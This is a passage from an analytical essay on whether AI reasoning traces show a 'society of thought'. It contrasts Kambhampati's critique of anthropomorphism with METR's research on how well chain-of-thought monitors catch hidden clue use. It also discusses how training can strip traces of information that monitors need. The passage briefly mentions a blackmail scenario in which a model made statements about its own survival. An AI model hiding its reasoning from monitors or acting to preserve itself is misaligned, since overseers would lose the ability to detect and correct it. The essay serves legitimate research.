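| Random directions of equal length (average of 50) | 26 | 26 |
| Feature 30939 | 55 | 55 |
| Feature 30939 with the words banned | 52 | 35 |
| "Try again" direction without dialogue | 54 | 37 |

Each difference between two steered conditions would have a standard error of about 2 points. In Case A, prompting further attempts produces the feature's full effect, so the conversational words are unnecessary. In Case B, more attempts help somewhat, but most of the gain depends on the wording. Researchers should also run the conditions on a model that learned to reason without a conversational teacher, and on a task where checking an answer is harder than doing a sum.

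Case B would be evidence only that the conversational form helps. To test whether the feature is connected to a second perspective, researchers could combine steering with the speaker test from the previous section. They would steer feature 30939 for a few tokens after a confident mistake, stop steering, and see whether the confidence moves to the direction for the other speaker or fades.

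## How traces get read as minds in conversation

The steering experiment used one small distilled model and one kind of arithmetic puzzle. By March 2026, two of its authors were citing it as evidence of a debate "inside every reasoning model". The wording had grown stronger in several steps, starting in the original paper.

### One finding, retold

Kim and colleagues define a society of thought as "text generation that simulates social exchange among multiple perspectives", which describes a kind of writing. But their abstract attributes better reasoning to a simulation that enables "debate among internal cognitive perspectives", which puts the perspectives inside the model. They say in the closing discussion that they take no side between a simulated group and a single mind, but neither the preprint abstract nor the ICML abstract includes this caveat.

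Kim and colleagues write "multi-agent interactions" in the abstract on Google's research site, but "multi-agent-like interactions" in the preprint. Without "-like", the phrase means that multiple agents are interacting, not just that something resembles such interactions. It isn't clear which version came first, so they may have added the hedge rather than dropped it.

James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the original paper, retold its finding with the theorist Benjamin Bratton in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). They ask what happens inside a reasoning model and answer, "A community conversation, as it turns out." They write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of models like DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. This conflates two kinds of evidence. For R1 and QwQ, the original paper has only a correlational estimate.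 Its causal evidence comes from experiments on smaller models, which steered one with 8 billion parameters and trained others with 3 billion.

Evans and colleagues add that nobody trained these models to produce societies of thought. That is doubtful for R1, since DeepSeek-AI rewrote its early training traces in a first-person style. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the exact nature of the behaviour is still unknown. Readers who see only the phrase "community conversation" would not guess that Evans is sceptical of treating language models as people. He co-wrote *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which calls the discourse about large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived".

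The Decoder's news article *Study finds AI reasoning models generate a "society of thought"* mentions "arguing voices" in the rest of its headline, but it reports the caveat accurately near the end. It says the models trained on monologues "stalled at 28 percent", although 28% was only their score at an early checkpoint.

VentureBeat's *AI models that simulate internal debate dramatically improve accuracy* omits the caveat. It says the model learning Countdown "spontaneously split into two distinct personas" and that one persona's remarks prompted the other to switch strategies. In the published trace, however, the call for a new approach did not change the strategy. VentureBeat also advises developers to build applications in which the model uses pronouns like "we", which had served as a sign of multiple personas, but Kim and colleagues report no test of whether the pronoun has any effect.

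The most quotable version had appeared in February in *Import AI 444*, an issue of the newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark concluded that language models are "becoming alive", but immediately restricted this to the sense that they must simulate a world of concepts, and even other minds, to solve hard problems. In that sense, a network that tracks what two characters in a story believe is already partly alive. The restricted claim, which Clark based on other research as well as this paper, is quite reasonable, though "must" goes beyond the evidence. But "alive" adds only associations with feeling and growth, and people will probably remember those.

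Clark also calls DeepSeek-V3 a base model and says the effect doesn't appear in it. But V3 is instruction-tuned, and the comparison of traces included no base models, so it can't show that the voices were absent before reinforcement learning.

### The case against reading traces as thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that human terms such as "reasoning trace" lead researchers into several bad assumptions. They prefer "intermediate tokens".

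Researchers assume that traces should be readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so DeepSeek-AI retrained the model on curated English text. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, this made the model less accurate. Researchers also assume that a valid trace and a correct answer go together, and that a longer trace means more effort on a harder problem. Some assume further that a model trained on an algorithm's traces has learned the algorithm. Searchformer's developers trained it on traces of A* search and described it as becoming "more optimal" than A* because its traces were shorter, even though A* already guarantees an optimal path.

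Researchers fairly often assume that traces explain answers. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed treated chain of thought as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of the 42 on medical AI and 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems.

Kambhampati and colleagues cite the maze experiments against this assumption, since small models learned well from traces of the wrong maze. They also cite a similar experiment on question answering, in which they trained Llama and Qwen models on questions that split into checkable parts. Models trained on correct traces often reached the right answer after an incorrect trace, and models trained on incorrect traces did even better.

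*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, which Kambhampati co-wrote, tested models trained only on valid solutions to synthetic word problems. A program could check every step of the models' traces. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. When problems needed 23 operations, 31.6% of correct answers came with an invalid trace, and about half of those traces had no syntax or arithmetic errors. They went wrong mostly by using the wrong quantity. For example, a step might use the number of manatees in a marsh instead of the number of salivary glands in a manatee, and still get the right sum because both numbers happen to be 21. A person skimming the trace would probably miss the error.

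In one study with human participants, DeepSeek-R1's long traces made better training data than traces that people found easy to follow, but participants rated R1's traces the least interpretable. In another, showing the trace or a summary of it made participants more likely to accept answers they couldn't check for themselves, whether the answers were right or wrong.

The second result is a problem for an interface that Evans proposed in comments to VentureBeat, which "systematically exposes internal debates to us" so that users can help calibrate the answer. If a trace raises trust in wrong answers, one that looks like a panel of reviewers could raise it further. An interface that highlighted unresolved objections might do better, but its designers should first compare it with showing the answer alone.

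Kambhampati and colleagues are less convincing on the word "aha". They argue that people say it when their mental state suddenly changes, whereas a model has no such state and its next step differs only by the one added token. But a network's activations also change from token to token, and they can reflect an event such as reaching the target, as Lee and colleagues found in their Countdown model. An "aha" could follow a similar internal event, though researchers would have to look for that event because the word isn't proof of it.

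As an alternative, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating the trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task $T$, a useful addition $PA$ is any text for which

$$P\big(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T + PA),\, T)\big) > P\big(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T),\, T)\big)$$

Here $\text{LLM}(x)$ is what the model writes after $x$, and $\text{Sol}(y, T)$ means that $y$ solves the task. The inequality does not require $PA$ to make sense to a person. In the Countdown trace, "that leaves out the 30" would count as helping if it raised accuracy, and so would gibberish with the same effect. The inequality defines when text helps but does not explain why. If an objection about the 30 helped on this puzzle and an equally fluent objection about the 25 did not, the obvious explanation would be the content of the objection.

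They criticise Kim and colleagues by name for analysis that is often qualitative and doesn't connect the story in the trace to the result. The criticism is only partly fair. Kim and colleagues did intervene, through steering and training, but their interventions don't separate the effect of conversation from the effects of longer traces, extra attempts and corrections.

### Traces as evidence for a monitor

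The resampling experiments found that some sentences measurably change the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues don't dispute this. They object to treating intermediate tokens as an explanation for the user, but exempt research on how those tokens help the model, citing the work of Bogdan and colleagues as an example.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, offers a stronger reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), which responds to earlier tests in which models used a hint without mentioning it in their traces. The researchers gave three models mathematics questions that were too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from answers in plain sight to small puzzles. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without writing out some steps. Only three of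 those runs had traces that plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue.

A trace can meet this standard even if the story it tells is false. In an invented example from METR, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 came from a dream, then adds 7 and answers 23. The dream is made up, but the trace contains all the arithmetic that led to the answer. The characters in a trace could also be fictional without making its steps less informative.

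The researchers also had another model, o3, read each trace without seeing the clue and judge whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. If only one run in 100 used a clue, about four in five of its alarms would be false, so such a monitor would need a second check. The conditions were also favourable, because an unnatural prompt made the models use the clues reliably, and the researchers tried prompting the models to hide their reasoning but did not train them to.

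Training can change how much a monitor learns from a trace. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that rewarding short traces can remove information that a monitor needs even if the model doesn't, and that further training can restore much of it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) suggests that traces reveal least about how a model formed its answer on the tasks where they help it most. Graph-planning puzzles account for most of that pattern, so it may not be general, but it conflicts with the hope that a monitor will be able to read the steps a model needs.

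Part of the dispute is about words. For Kambhampati and colleagues, a trace has meaning if it leads logically to the solution in a way a user could follow. METR asks whether the trace contains enough information to detect what the model did, and recommends treating it as a tool rather than a narrative. A trace can fail the first test and still be useful to a monitor.

The word "reasoning" causes similar trouble. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI describes a model as "reasoning like a human would", while Kambhampati describes such models as doing "approximate retrieval", which is closer to pattern matching. Both accept that an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in May 2026. They do disagree about how the models work, but *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces* is right that arguments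 over the word make no progress until people define it.

The sides do disagree on two practical questions. Kambhampati and colleagues consider it unwise to rely on traces for safety monitoring and would verify the model's answers instead. That works for a proof, but it helps less when a model passes a test by cheating and the answer looks fine. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes evaluations that could inform this dispute. They compare a monitor that reads only the trace, one that reads only the model's actions, and one that reads everything. If adding the trace to the actions didn't improve monitoring, a monitor could do without it.

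Kambhampati and colleagues would let developers optimise intermediate tokens for accuracy alone, even if the tokens no longer resembled language. But Korbak and colleagues want developers to keep traces readable because monitors depend on them. Even with better definitions, developers may have to give up some accuracy or some oversight.

### Five inferences that fail, and the opposite mistake

The word "we" in a reasoning trace doesn't show that the trace has more than one speaker. Kim and colleagues write that two personas in a Countdown trace "explicitly recognize their collectivity" by using "we", but mathematicians who work alone also write "we", as in "we now divide by 4". Even a switch between "I" and "you" would only show that the model can write dialogue.

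In people, a trait is a disposition that persists across situations. The judge gave DeepSeek-R1's "Critical Verifier" the lowest possible score for agreeableness based on the tone of a few passages in one chemistry problem, but one problem can't show whether the disposition persists.

The word "but" in a reasoning trace can make a correction look like a disagreement. In "30 − 25 is 5, but we need 8", nobody holds the opposing view. A correction replaces one position with another, whereas a disagreement needs two positions that persist together for a while. A judge that counts "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives doesn't distinguish between the two.

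**Independence from turn-taking.** Agreement between two people is good evidence when they worked separately. If each is right 80% of the time and there is only one possible wrong answer, then when they agree, they are right with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If the second person simply goes along with the first, the figure stays at 80%. The voices in a trace don't work separately, and the alternation of turns doesn't show whether a later voice's approval adds almost nothing, as much as a real second opinion, or something in between.

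Exclamations in a reasoning trace don't help to answer whether language models have experiences. People write "Oh!" and "Nice, we've hit the target!" when they are surprised or pleased, and a model trained on human text will write them in similar places. Such lines can be a poor guide even to behaviour, as the statements about survival were in Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenario.

A passage can be useful even if the model learned its form by imitation. Kambhampati and colleagues come close to the opposite mistake, concluding that such a passage does nothing, when they suggest that any readable meaning may be a "fortuitous coincidence" of the training data. The word-problem models in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* learned their traces entirely by imitation. On problems with 20 operations, more than any in their training, they got 83.3% right, compared with 18.0% for a model trained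 to answer without a trace. The imitated steps were evidently useful, even though some of the traces were invalid. The paper describes its conclusions as narrower than "chain-of-thought does not matter."

### Matching the wording to the evidence

As Quanta Magazine recounts, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that programmers who named a routine UNDERSTAND were assuming what they needed to show. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and advised programmers to call the routine G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

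The trick also works on voices. If the "Critical Verifier" is renamed "segment type 4", it still makes sense to claim that segments of type 4 contain corrections, and an experimenter could test whether removing them lowers accuracy. But it now sounds odd to call segment type 4 disagreeable, because the old name was the main reason that description seemed to fit.

The table below applies this to three possible sentences about the first section's invented Countdown trace, which ends with "Good." Each cell gives the strongest wording that a positive result would support if the experiment included the controls from the earlier sections.

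| Evidence | "A careful voice caught the mistake." | "The voices argued their way to the answer." | "The model was pleased with its solution." |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace alone | The trace contains a correction that reads like a second person's. | The trace proposes one sum, rejects it and proposes another. | The trace ends with "Good." |
| Resampling without the passage's content changes the outcome | Writing the correction makes a valid answer more likely. | Writing the rejection makes the second sum more likely. | Writing an approval makes the model more likely to stop. |
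| Flat wording with the same content changes the outcome | Wording the correction as an interruption makes it more effective. | Wording the exchange as dialogue makes the second sum more likely. | "Good" affects stopping more than "This is valid" does. |
| A probe finds a matching state across puzzles and wordings | An internal state recurs with the careful voice. | Two distinguishable internal states recur, one with each voice. | An internal state recurs when a solution passes its checks. |
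| Erasing the state has a selective effect | That state helps the model catch this kind of mistake. | The two states make different contributions to the answer. | That state helps determine when the model stops. |

The claim in a later row can be true even if the earlier ones are not, as with the four claims in the first section. Someone with evidence for one claim should use the wording in its row, even if the next claim seems likely.

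No row in the table provides enough evidence to support the word "argued." Two states could contribute differently without either one responding to the other. Researchers could justify the word by showing that the state associated with the hasty voice changes when the careful voice's objection is sound, but not when it is equally confident and unsound. The table has no such test for "pleased," because these experiments measure only what a model writes and computes.
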